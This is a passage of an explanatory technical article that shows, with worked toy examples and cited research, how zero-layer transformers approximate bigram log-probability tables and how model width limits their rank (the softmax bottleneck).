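# Zero-layer transformers as low-rank approximations of bigram statistics

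## What is a zero-layer transformer, and what is a bigram table?

A zero-layer transformer is a language model made of only two matrices. The embedding matrix turns the current token, or piece of text, into a list of numbers, and the unembedding matrix turns that list into a score for every token that could come next. A bigram table records how often each token follows each other token. A zero-layer transformer can learn only what is in this table. The table is usually far too big for the two matrices to hold exactly, so the trained model is a compressed approximation of it.

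A language model is any program that assigns a probability to each possible next word. The transformer is the neural-network design behind GPT-3 and most of its successors, and it normally has many layers between the two matrices (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP block, a small network that works on one position in the text at a time. A zero-layer transformer has the two matrices but no layers between them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

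### One token through the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens, and the complete set of them is the vocabulary. Its size, V, is about 50,000 in the models that Elhage and colleagues trained. They note that "Ralph" is one token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space. Some of what a model learns about token pairs is therefore how words are spelled.

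The two-sentence text "the cat sat on the mat. the dog sat on the cat." is a small enough example to work through by hand. If the full stop counts as a token, the vocabulary has seven tokens: *the*, *cat*, *dog*, *mat*, *sat*, *on* and the full stop.

Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The token *the* is first in the list above, so its one-hot vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

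The embedding matrix, W_E, has d rows and V columns, where d is the model width and each column belongs to one token. Multiplying W_E by a token's one-hot vector selects that token's column, which is its embedding. Real models have widths in the hundreds or thousands, but suppose that d is 2 and that the column for *the* is (2, 1). In a real model, these numbers start out random and training adjusts them.

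The unembedding matrix, W_U, has V rows and d columns, with one row for each possible next token. The model computes a next token's score, or logit, by multiplying its row by the current token's embedding, entry by entry, and adding up the results (a dot product). If the embedding of *the* is (2, 1) and the row for *cat* is (1.5, 0), the logit of *cat* after *the* is 1.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 3.

Logits may be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

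P(b | a) = exp(z_b) / Σ_c exp(z_c)

Here a is the current token, z_b is the logit of the next token b, and c ranges over the whole vocabulary. Using invented rows for the other six tokens, we get the following prediction after *the*.

| Next token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−1, −1) | −3.0 | 0.001 |
| cat | (1.5, 0) | 3.0 | 0.499 |
| dog | (1, 0.3) | 2.3 | 0.248 |
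| mat | (0.9, 0.5) | 2.3 | 0.248 |
| sat | (−2, 1) | −3.0 | 0.001 |
| on | (−1.5, 0) | −3.0 | 0.001 |
| . | (0, −3) | −3.0 | 0.001 |

Softmax never returns exactly zero. Even *on*, which makes no sense after *the*, keeps about one chance in 800.

Training also needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the next token is *cat*, the loss at this position is 0.70. For *dog* it is 1.39, and for an unlikely token like *sat* it is 6.69. The loss on a whole text is the average over its positions, and training gradually adjusts the numbers in both matrices to reduce that average. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over seven tokens would have a loss of ln 7, or 1.95, at every position. With 50,000 tokens, the loss would be 10.82.

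### Why the whole model is one matrix

Nothing happens between the two multiplications, so they collapse into one. Write t for the one-hot vector of the current token. The logits are W_U(W_E t), which is the same as (W_U W_E)t, and the entire model up to the softmax is therefore

T = W_U W_E

W_U W_E is a matrix with V rows and V columns. Columns stand for current tokens and rows for next tokens, so the entry in row b and column a is the logit of b after a. In the toy model, the column for *the* is the list of seven logits in the table above. Elhage and colleagues use this layout. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses it too, and defines a transformer as a d by V embedding matrix, a stack of layers, and a V by d unembedding matrix. With no layers, and ignoring positions, the transformer reduces to W_U W_E.

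No other token of the text appears anywhere in that formula. In a full transformer each position in the text has its own vector, and only attention moves information from one position's vector to another's. The MLP blocks and the unembedding treat every position separately. Without attention, the vector at the last position holds what the last token put there and nothing more. "She fed the" and "he parked outside the" get identical predictions, because both end in *the*. (Adding MLP blocks alone would not change this. The prediction would still depend on the current token only, though a single matrix product would no longer describe it.)

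### Counting pairs

A bigram is a sequence of two tokens, and a bigram model predicts the next token from the current one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate the loss of context in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* with the phrase "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where a bigram model predicts the next word from "beautifully" alone. The assumption that the last word is enough is a Markov assumption. People who build language models by counting make it because long contexts are too rare to count. A zero-layer transformer has to make it because its architecture lets it use only the current token.

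The two-sentence text has 14 tokens and so 13 neighbouring pairs. Sorting the pairs by current token (columns) and next token (rows) gives the counts:

| Next ↓ / current → | the | cat | dog | mat | sat | on | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
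| on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To turn counts into probabilities, divide each column by its total. The column for *the* adds up to 4, so *cat* gets 2/4 = 0.5, *dog* and *mat* get 1/4 = 0.25 each, and the other four tokens get 0. In symbols, with C(a, b) for the number of times b follows a,

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / Σ_c C(a, c)

Doing this for every column produces the bigram table, a V by V table of probabilities in which each column adds up to 1. The rows of W_U in the toy model were made up to match the first column, which is why softmax returned 0.499, 0.248 and 0.248. In a real model, training pulls the logits towards the logarithms of the bigram probabilities, because these probabilities give the lowest possible loss when predicting from the current token alone.

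Jurafsky and Martin's tables have current words as rows, so each of their rows corresponds to a column here. Their example on real data uses 9,332 sentences from the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a dialogue system that answered questions about restaurants, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is about 0.33. Other entries reflect grammar, such as the verbs that usually follow "to", or the food people wanted, such as "chinese", which follows "want" six times as often as "english" does.

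Most cells in a bigram table are zero. Jurafsky and Martin show the counts for eight words that tend to occur together, and even there half of the 64 cells are zero. Eight words drawn at random would give more zeros. In the cat-and-dog text, 39 of 49 cells are zero, some only because the text is short. For example, "The dog." is good English, but *dog* never comes before a full stop in these two sentences.

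### How much smaller the two matrices are

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bigram table has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries. At a width of 768, typical of the models in the Anthropic study, W_E and W_U each have 768 × 50,000 = 38.4 million numbers, for a total of 76.8 million, or about 3% of the table. If each number takes four bytes of memory, the table needs 10 gigabytes and the two matrices together need about 0.3 gigabytes.

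These sizes are realistic. The language model in *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a programming notebook, has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, so its embedding and unembedding have 38.6 million entries each. This model uses tied weights, meaning that the embedding and unembedding share one matrix, so it stores those entries only once. Elhage and colleagues' zero-layer transformer has two separate matrices.

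In general, the two matrices hold 2dV numbers and the table holds V², a ratio of 2d/V. The model therefore has fewer numbers to set than the table has cells as long as the width d is less than half the vocabulary size, which here means less than 25,000. The exact constraint is that the rank of T, the number of its linearly independent columns, cannot exceed d.

The 3% figure somewhat overstates the space the matrices save, because a program that counts pairs doesn't need to store the zeros. A text of N tokens can fill at most N − 1 cells of the table, so on a small corpus, a list of the pairs that occur may well take less space than W_E and W_U. The comparison with 2.5 billion is fair if the goal is a next-token probability for every possible pair, which a zero-layer transformer supplies.

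### Where the model comes from, and what it leaves out

Elhage and colleagues published their study on 22 December 2021. They work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's numbers what computation it performs, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Large transformers were too complicated to start with, so they began with the smallest possible ones. They cover the zero-layer transformer in only a few lines, then add one layer of attention. They describe this one-layer model as a bigram model combined with "skip-trigrams", rules in which an earlier token also affects the prediction (an earlier "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "in"). With two attention layers, heads in the second layer can build on the output of heads in the first, which allows more powerful ways of using context. The product W_U W_E also appears in these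 larger models as the direct path, the route from embedding to output that passes through no layer.

Bigram predictions are a good starting point. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the parts of trained transformers that make these predictions, which they call "arguably the simplest nontrivial" ones. They also point out that a bigram prediction exists for every possible input, which is not true of most behaviours that researchers isolate in language models.

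The architecture of the zero-layer transformer is older than its name. *AfriVEC* (2021), a paper on word vectors for the African languages Fon and Nobiin, describes the one-word version of word2vec, a 2013 method for learning vectors that represent words. One matrix reduces a one-hot vector to a short vector, a second expands that to one score per word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is the same architecture as a zero-layer transformer, although people usually train word2vec for the vectors rather than the predictions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that much of their mathematics was not new.

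The formula T = W_U W_E also leaves out three things that real transformers often have. The easiest to add back is the bias, a fixed number for each next token that the model adds to that token's logit whatever the current token is. Biases are a convenient way to record that some tokens are common everywhere. Elhage and colleagues note that a model without biases can imitate one that has them by keeping one dimension of its vectors always at 1. In a zero-layer transformer, this means adding a row of ones to the bottom of W_E and the biases as an extra column of W_U. T is then still a product of two matrices, but the width increases by one.

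Layer normalisation is a rescaling step that keeps a network's vectors at a steady size. It subtracts from each vector the average of its entries, divides by their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In a zero-layer transformer, a given token always has the same embedding, so its spread is fixed, whereas in a deep network the spread at a position changes with the context. The division can therefore be folded into that token's column of W_E. The learned scale goes into W_U, and the shift becomes a bias. Layer normalisation still forces all the embeddings to have the same length before the learned scaling, so the model cannot make one token's predictions sharper than another's just by giving it a longer vector.

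Leaving out positions is the only omission that could change what kind of model this is. Elhage and colleagues' transformers use a token's position only inside attention, in the queries and keys that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to. Without attention, position has no effect. Many other transformers add a position vector to the embedding, and the definition in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* also includes positions in the embedded input. If p is the vector for the current position, the logits of a zero-layer model become W_U W_E t + W_U p. The second term depends on the position but not on the current token, so the model could learn, for instance, that some tokens are more likely at the start of a document. It would then be a bigram model with a correction for position, and its predictions would no longer depend on the current token alone.

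## Why does training push the product of the two matrices towards bigram log-probabilities?

A model that sees only the current token gets its lowest loss by predicting the bigram probabilities. Logits equal to the logarithms of those probabilities produce this prediction, because softmax undoes the logarithm. The proof is simplest when W_U W_E can be any V by V matrix, which requires d to be at least V, but d is far smaller than that in real models.

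### Grouping the loss by current token

The loss is the average of −log Q(b | a) over all neighbouring pairs in the training text, where Q(b | a) is the model's probability for next token b after current token a. A zero-layer transformer makes the same prediction every time a appears, so we can collect all the pairs that begin with a. Let P(a) be the share of pairs that begin with a, and P(b | a) the bigram probability from the counts. Then

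L = −Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b | a) log Q(b | a)

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups the loss in this way for contexts of any length, and *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) does the same for word2vec's original softmax loss. The next step is to replace log Q with log P − log(P/Q), which splits the loss in two:

L = −Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b | a) log P(b | a) + Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b | a) log [P(b | a) / Q(b | a)]

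The first term is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token given the current one. It contains no Q, so training cannot change it. In the second term, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one. In general,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_b P(b) log [P(b) / Q(b)]

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This follows from log x ≤ x − 1. With x = Q/P, the negative of the divergence is at most (Σ Q) − 1, which cannot exceed zero. The loss is the conditional entropy plus the excess loss, which is the average of the KL divergences weighted by how common each current token is.

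In the cat-and-dog text, the entropy after *the* is 1.04, because *cat*, *dog* and *mat* follow it with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy after *cat* is 0.69, and after every other token it is zero, because only one token follows each of them. Of the 13 pairs, 4 begin with *the* and 2 with *cat*, so the conditional entropy is (4 × 1.04 + 2 × 0.69)/13, or about 0.43. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/7 has a loss of 1.95, of which 1.52 is excess.

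The excess is zero only if Q(b | a) = P(b | a) for every current token that occurs. The best logits are therefore

T_ba = log P(b | a) + k_a

where k_a is any constant for current token a.

The same argument applies to large models. Izzo (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that the counted distribution after each context minimises the loss of any model that can represent arbitrary functions of its input. Izzo compared this distribution with the predictions of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and come with their training data. For about 20% of a sample of contexts balanced by length and frequency, the two distributions were almost identical, differing by at most 0.0056 in the probability of any set of tokens. For the rest, the difference varied widely, and the models did surprisingly badly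 on frequent contexts that many different tokens can follow. A single common word like *the* is such a context, so the existence of an optimum doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

### How gradient descent moves the logits

Gradient descent changes each number in a model in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single logit, the slope of the loss is

∂L/∂T_ba = P(a) [Q(b | a) − P(b | a)]

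*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives this formula for language models in general. When the model gives a pair too little probability, the slope is negative and the logit rises, and when it gives too much, the logit falls. Suppose all logits in the seven-token example start at zero, so every probability is 1/7. The slope for *cat* after *the* is 4/13 × (0.143 − 0.5) = −0.110, and for *on* after *the* it is 4/13 × 0.143 = 0.044. The logit for *cat* rises two and a half times as fast as the logit for *on* falls.

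The factor P(a) makes the columns of common tokens converge faster. *The* begins four pairs and *dog* only one, so an error of the same size produces a quarter of the gradient in the column for *dog*. With unlimited width, P(a) affects only the speed of training, because every column can eventually be right. In a narrow model the columns cannot all be right, so P(a) also affects which ones end up wrong.

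However, training adjusts W_U and W_E rather than T directly. The loss is not convex in the two matrices together, so in principle training could stall before it reaches the optimum. If G is the matrix of slopes above, the gradient for W_U is G W_Eᵀ. When the columns of W_E are linearly independent, this gradient is zero only if G is zero. A wide model can therefore stall away from the optimum only if some embeddings are linear combinations of others. In the extreme case, both matrices are all zeros, so both gradients are zero. Random starting values avoid this.

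### What the optimum leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to every logit in a column multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. In the earlier example, *cat*, *dog* and *mat* had logits of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 after *the*, and their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. Each logit exceeds its log-probability by the same constant k_a, which is about 3.69 in this column and can take any value in another.

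Logits from different columns are therefore not comparable. If *cat* has a logit of 3 after *the* and *sat* has a logit of 1 after *dog*, we can't tell from the logits which pair is more probable. Differences within a column are meaningful. *Cat* is twice as likely as *dog*, so their logits, 3.0 and 2.3, differ by about the logarithm of 2, or 0.7. A penalty on large weights would determine the constants. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logits in each column then add up to zero. Without a penalty, the constants depend on the starting values.

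The two matrices have a second kind of freedom, which leaves even the logits unchanged. Take any invertible d by d matrix M, and replace W_E with M W_E and W_U with W_U M⁻¹. The product is the same:

(W_U M⁻¹)(M W_E) = W_U W_E

In the toy model, *the* has the embedding (2, 1) and *cat* has the row (1.5, 0). Let M add the second coordinate of each embedding to the first. The embedding of *the* becomes (3, 1), and the row for *cat* becomes (1.5, −1.5). The logit is 1.5 × 3 − 1.5 × 1 = 3, as before. Since this equivalent model has −1.5 where the original has 0, the original 0 does not show that *cat* has nothing to do with the second coordinate.

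At a width of 768, M has 589,824 entries that can vary without changing any prediction. Elhage and colleagues describe a special case in larger transformers, where rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the model's main vector leaves its behaviour the same. They say this vector has no "privileged basis". A weight penalty narrows the choice of M to rotations and reflections, because stretching the coordinates would generally change the size of the weights. These preserve the angles between embeddings, but a general M does not. Whether two tokens have similar embeddings therefore depends on which of the equivalent models training reached, and only the product W_U W_E is the same in all of them.

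The name "unembedding" can also mislead. If W_U reversed the embedding, W_U W_E would be the identity matrix, and the model would always rate the current token as the most likely next token. Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting W_U to be the inverse of W_E, because the product has to represent which tokens follow which.

### Separating frequency from association

A token may be likely after another because the two belong together, or simply because it is common everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) separates these. It compares how often two tokens occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

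PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the share of all pairs that consist of a followed by b, and P(b) is the share that end in b. Because P(a, b) = P(a) P(b | a), the formula rearranges to

log P(b | a) = log P(b) + PMI(a, b)

*Cat* is the next token in 2 of the 13 pairs, so log P(*cat*) = log(2/13) = −1.87. After *the*, its probability is 0.5, so log P(*cat* | *the*) = log 0.5 = −0.69. The PMI is the difference, 1.18, which is the log of 3.25, because *cat* is 3.25 times as likely after *the* as it is overall.

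*Dog* is half as likely as *cat* after *the*, but its PMI with *the* is the same. *Dog* is the next token in 1 of the 13 pairs, so its probability rises from 1/13 overall to 1/4 after *the*, again a factor of 3.25. Both nouns occur only after *the*, so their logits differ only because *cat* is more common.

The log P(b) term adds the same list of numbers to every column of T. A single dimension of the model or a bias can store this list. PMI differs from column to column, so it takes up the rest of the width.

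### The parallel with word2vec

PMI also appears in the analysis of word2vec, which has the same two-matrix architecture. *word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) starts from word2vec's original aim, which was to maximise the softmax probability of the words near a given word. Softmax is slow to compute because its denominator includes the whole vocabulary, so word2vec's developers introduced a faster substitute called negative sampling. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg found that with negative sampling and enough dimensions, the product of the two matrices is the PMI table minus a constant.

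Negative sampling trains the model to classify word pairs as real (taken from the text) or fake, instead of predicting the next word. The model assigns a pair the probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) of being real, where x is the dot product of the two words' vectors. For every real pair, training draws k fakes by keeping the first word and sampling the second with probability proportional to its frequency.

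To find the best x for one pair of words, collect the terms in which it appears. Let A be the number of times the pair occurs in the text and B the expected number of times it occurs as a fake. Training maximises

A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives A σ(−x) = B σ(x), and because σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, the solution is x = log(A/B). If a and b occur C(a) and C(b) times among D pairs, then B = k C(a) C(b)/D, and so

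x = log [C(a, b) D / (C(a) C(b))] − log k = PMI(a, b) − log k

In our small text, if we count only next words, *the cat* occurs twice. With one fake per real pair (k = 1), we expect 4 × 2/13 = 0.62 fake copies of *the cat*, so x = log 3.25 = 1.18, which is the PMI from before. With k = 5, x drops to −0.43.

Elhage and colleagues cite this result as a parallel to the zero-layer transformer, but the two losses have different optima. Softmax makes the probabilities in each column sum to 1, so only the differences between a column's logits matter. Negative sampling classifies each pair separately as real or fake, so its optimum fixes the exact value of every entry. That optimum also subtracts log P(b), the log of the word's overall frequency, because common words are common among the fakes too. If we drew the fakes uniformly from the vocabulary instead, B would be k C(a)/V and the solution would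 be log P(b | a) + log(V/k). These are the zero-layer transformer's logits, with the same constant in every column.

Noise-contrastive estimation, which also trains on real and random examples, is a closer relative. Levy and Goldberg show that its optimum is the log conditional probability minus log k. Negative sampling can also give next-word probabilities if we multiply the word's frequency back in, and *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) builds a language model this way.

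Word2vec also defines pairs differently, normally using a window on both sides of a word, so *cat* is a neighbour of *the* whether it comes before or after. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used two words on each side, in 1.5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533. With k = 1, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. Both models have far fewer dimensions than words, so some error is unavoidable.

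### Pairs that never occur

If b never follows a in the training text, P(b | a) is zero, so its logarithm and the PMI are both minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg call the resulting PMI matrix "ill-defined". Word-vector methods commonly set these cells to 0, but then a pair that never occurs scores higher than a pair that occurs less often than chance, which has a negative score. Replacing every negative value with 0 removes this inconsistency but discards all negative associations. Smoothing the counts also avoids infinities, but it changes the probabilities that the model is trained to match.

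Softmax never returns exactly zero for finite logits, so the loss always stays above the conditional entropy, as Thrampoulidis proves. If a model has the right proportions among the tokens that follow a token *a*, but gives a total probability of ε to those that never do, its excess loss after *a* is −log(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. Our toy model gives about 0.005 to the four tokens that never follow *the*, and its excess loss there is 0.005.

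Training can always reduce this excess by lowering the unwanted logits further, but they fall more and more slowly. For an unseen pair, the slope of the loss is P(a) Q(b | a), which shrinks along with the probability. If gradient descent acted on the logits directly, each further drop of 1 would take about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. In practice, the logits stop falling when training ends or when a penalty on large weights balances the slope.

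### Where the weights go as they grow

Because the optimum is infinite, the weights keep growing, and Thrampoulidis found the direction they grow in for a model that trains only the unembedding and keeps the embeddings fixed. The result needs two conditions. Some W_U must give the right log-odds among the tokens that follow each context, and some direction of change must lower the logits of all the unseen tokens relative to the seen ones without changing those log-odds. Both hold if the embeddings are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are distinct contexts (here, distinct current tokens). Gradient descent then brings the loss arbitrarily close to the conditional entropy. The part of W_U that sets the log-odds converges to fixed values, while the rest grows forever. Its direction approaches the one that gives the largest gap between the logits of seen and unseen tokens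 for weights of a given size.

Zhao and colleagues extended this to training both matrices. Their model gives every context a freely adjustable vector. For a deep transformer this is an idealisation, but it describes a zero-layer transformer exactly, and their appendix notes that a version of word2vec which sees only the previous word fits their framework. They add a penalty on the squared size of both matrices and let it shrink towards zero. With d at least V, the logits approach

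T ≈ T_in + R · T_mm

where R grows without limit. T_in contains the log-odds of the pairs that occur. T_mm depends only on which pairs occur, not on how often. It gives all seen tokens in a column the same logit and all unseen tokens a logit at least 1 lower. Of all the matrices that do this, it has the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be small for matrices of low rank.

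T_mm can be hard to compute, so Zhao and colleagues also propose a simple stand-in. They write 1 for each pair that occurs and 0 for each that doesn't, then subtract each column's average from its entries. They prove that the stand-in is exact in a perfectly symmetric case, and in their experiments it was usually close. In the column for *the*, three of the seven tokens occur, so *cat*, *dog* and *mat* get 4/7 and the other four get −3/7. T_in adds 0.46 to *cat* and −0.23 to each of *dog* and *mat*. As R increases, the prediction after *the* changes as follows.

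| R | cat | dog | mat | Four unseen tokens together | Excess loss after *the* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.221 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.558 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.146 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.496 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |

*Cat* is twice as likely as *dog* in every row. Only the probability of the unseen tokens changes.

Two tokens with the same set of possible successors therefore end up with embeddings that point in the same direction, even if the successors occur in completely different proportions. For example, one token might be followed by "yes" nine times out of ten and by "no" once, with these numbers reversed for the other token. The model can still predict the correct proportions for each token, because the difference between their embeddings stays finite while the part they share keeps growing. A pair that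 occurs once counts as much in T_mm as a pair that occurs a million times, so on a real corpus the direction would depend partly on accidents and typing errors.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on the two-matrix model with 10 tokens, 10 dimensions and 95 contexts. They trained it with stochastic gradient descent and a very small weight penalty until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy. The weights grew, the log-odds stayed near their predicted values, and the logits formed the predicted pattern. A four-layer transformer gave similar results on a simplified set of children's stories with 104 tokens, a width of 128 and about 400 distinct contexts.

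The singular directions of T_mm may also be easier to interpret than coordinates, since a change of basis doesn't affect them. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) took sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]" and made a centred table of which subjects occur with which attributes. The table's first singular direction separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. They argue, from a simplified model with a squared-error loss, that training learns the directions with the largest singular values first.

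How much of this applies to ordinary training is less certain. When both matrices are trained, the proof covers a penalty that shrinks to zero, and Zhao and colleagues treat gradient descent as similar without proving that it is. They also acknowledge that the loss of current large models doesn't get close enough to the entropy for the limit to describe them. The final pattern can take a long time to appear. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 inputs made of an ID, a colour and a shape, each with a single correct output. At epoch 30, the models' vectors were grouped by shared colour and shape. By epoch 10,000, the largest model had moved towards the limiting pattern, in which only the output matters. A zero-layer transformer's one-hot inputs share no such features, but it could be just as slow to reach its limit.

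The least realistic assumption is about the width. The theorem for both matrices needs at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768 has about one dimension for every 65 tokens. Zhao and colleagues suspect that natural language may allow solutions of lower rank, but they leave this question open.

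## How does model width limit the table?

A narrow model computes all V logits after a token from only d numbers, so the logits cannot vary independently. As a result, the model cannot match most bigram tables exactly.

### The rank of the logits

Each column of T is W_U multiplied by one token's embedding, so it is a linear combination of the d columns of W_U, weighted by the embedding's entries. At most d such combinations can be linearly independent, so the rank of T is at most d.

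The toy model from the first section has a width of 2, and its rows of W_U for *cat*, *dog* and *mat* are (1.5, 0), (1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.5). The row for *mat* is 1.667 times the row for *dog* minus 0.511 times the row for *cat*. The logits obey the same equation whatever the current token is:

z_mat = 1.667 z_dog − 0.511 z_cat

At width 2, each token's row of W_U has two numbers. Any three such rows are linearly dependent, so the logits of *dog*, *cat* and *mat* satisfy a linear equation whatever the current token is. After *the*, the logits of *dog* and *cat* are 2.3 and 3, so the equation gives 2.3 for *mat*. A different embedding for *the* would change all three logits, but they would still satisfy the equation. Training can change the equation's coefficients by changing W_U, but it cannot remove the equation. At width d, any d + 1 rows are linearly dependent, so the logits of any d +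 1 tokens satisfy an equation of this kind.

The table of log-probabilities can have a rank one higher. Softmax divides by a sum, so in logarithms it subtracts a normaliser n_a that depends only on the current token:

log Q(b | a) = T_ba − n_a, where n_a = log Σ_c exp(T_ca)

Within a column, n_a is the same for every next token, so subtracting it adds a multiple of the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) to the column. Every column of the log-probability table is therefore a combination of the d columns of W_U and the all-ones vector, so the table's rank is at most d + 1. Godey and Artzi use the same proof. The extra dimension gives the model no extra freedom, because the logits already determine n_a.

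### Which tables a given width can match exactly

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) turned this bound into an exact condition and named the problem. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and summarise what they have read so far in a vector. Their matrices have contexts as rows, so the argument below is the transpose of theirs.

Let A be the table of true log-probabilities, and assume for now that no probability is zero. A model is exact if and only if each column of T equals the matching column of A plus a constant. Matching columns of any two such matrices T differ only by a multiple of the all-ones vector, so the ranks of the two matrices differ by at most 1.

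The theorem is that a model of width d can match the table exactly if and only if at least one of these shifted versions of A has rank d or less. If the model is exact, T is one of the shifted versions, and its rank is at most d. Conversely, any V by V matrix of rank d or less is the product of a V by d matrix and a d by V matrix, which can serve as W_U and W_E. Yang and colleagues have to assume that the network can assign any vector to any context, but this assumption is unnecessary for a zero-layer transformer because every current token has its own column of W_E.

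The best shift subtracts each column's average from that column, so that every column sums to zero. Centring the table this way multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which cannot raise the rank, and turns every shifted version of A into the same centred table. No shifted version can therefore have a lower rank than the centred one, so the width a table needs is exactly the rank of its centred log table.

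The centred table's rank is either rank(A) or rank(A) − 1. So if d is less than rank(A) − 1, the model must predict wrongly for at least one context, as Yang and colleagues conclude. A rank(A) of at most d + 1 doesn't guarantee that a model can be exact, although Godey and Artzi state that it does. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the next-token probabilities are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) after some tokens and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) after the others. The log table has rank 2, so a width of 1 meets their condition. But the centred table also has rank 2, so the model needs a width of 2.

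A width of V − 1 is enough for any table without zeros, because columns that add up to zero have at most V − 1 independent directions. No smaller width is enough for every table. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026) prove this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* for models that predict missing facts in a database. Those models have the same kind of output layer, with entities in place of tokens.

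With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768, the model can match the bigram table exactly only if the centred log table has rank at most 768, less than 2% of the maximum possible. Yang and colleagues suspect that natural language needs a higher rank, although Izzo found that low-rank logits approximate a sample of real next-token distributions well.

### Full-rank probabilities from low-rank logits

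The limit applies to logits, not probabilities. A model of width 1 can produce a probability table of full rank, because softmax exponentiates each logit separately, which can make dependent columns independent. For example, let the three rows of W_U be 0, log 2 and log 3, and the three embeddings be 0, 1 and 2. The table below gives the logits for each current token, with the probabilities in brackets.

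| Next token | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (1/3) | 0 (1/6) | 0 (1/14) |
| 2 | 0 (1/3) | log 2 (2/6) | 2 log 2 (4/14) |
| 3 | 0 (1/3) | log 3 (3/6) | 2 log 3 (9/14) |

The logits in the last column are twice those in the middle one, so T has rank 1. The exponentials of the logits form the columns (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 4, 9), which are linearly independent. Dividing each column by its sum doesn't change that, so the probability table has rank 3. The same construction works for a vocabulary of any size.

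The constraint still holds, but it is visible only in ratios of probabilities. For any embedding, the log of the probability ratio between tokens 3 and 1 is log 3/log 2, or about 1.58, times the log of the ratio between tokens 2 and 1. Badreddine and colleagues describe the possible predictions as a smooth d-dimensional surface inside the space of all distributions. At width 1 this surface is a curve, which can bend through many dimensions without filling them.

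A low-rank probability table can still need a large width. If every column is a mixture of the same two distributions in different proportions, the table has rank 2, but its logarithm can have a much higher rank because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. Yang and colleagues used this fact to address the bottleneck. Their "mixture of softmaxes" computes several softmax distributions for each context and averages the probabilities. Averaging the vectors before a single softmax would not help, because the result would be another vector of width d.

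On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the mixture lowered the perplexity of a strong recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, which is the number of equally likely choices that would give the same loss. On a task without a bottleneck, predicting single characters from an alphabet of a few dozen with hundreds of dimensions, the mixture and the ordinary softmax both reached 1.49 bits per character. This fits the explanation that the mixture helps by removing the bottleneck, though the two tasks differ in more than vocabulary size.

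### Four city names in three, two and one dimensions

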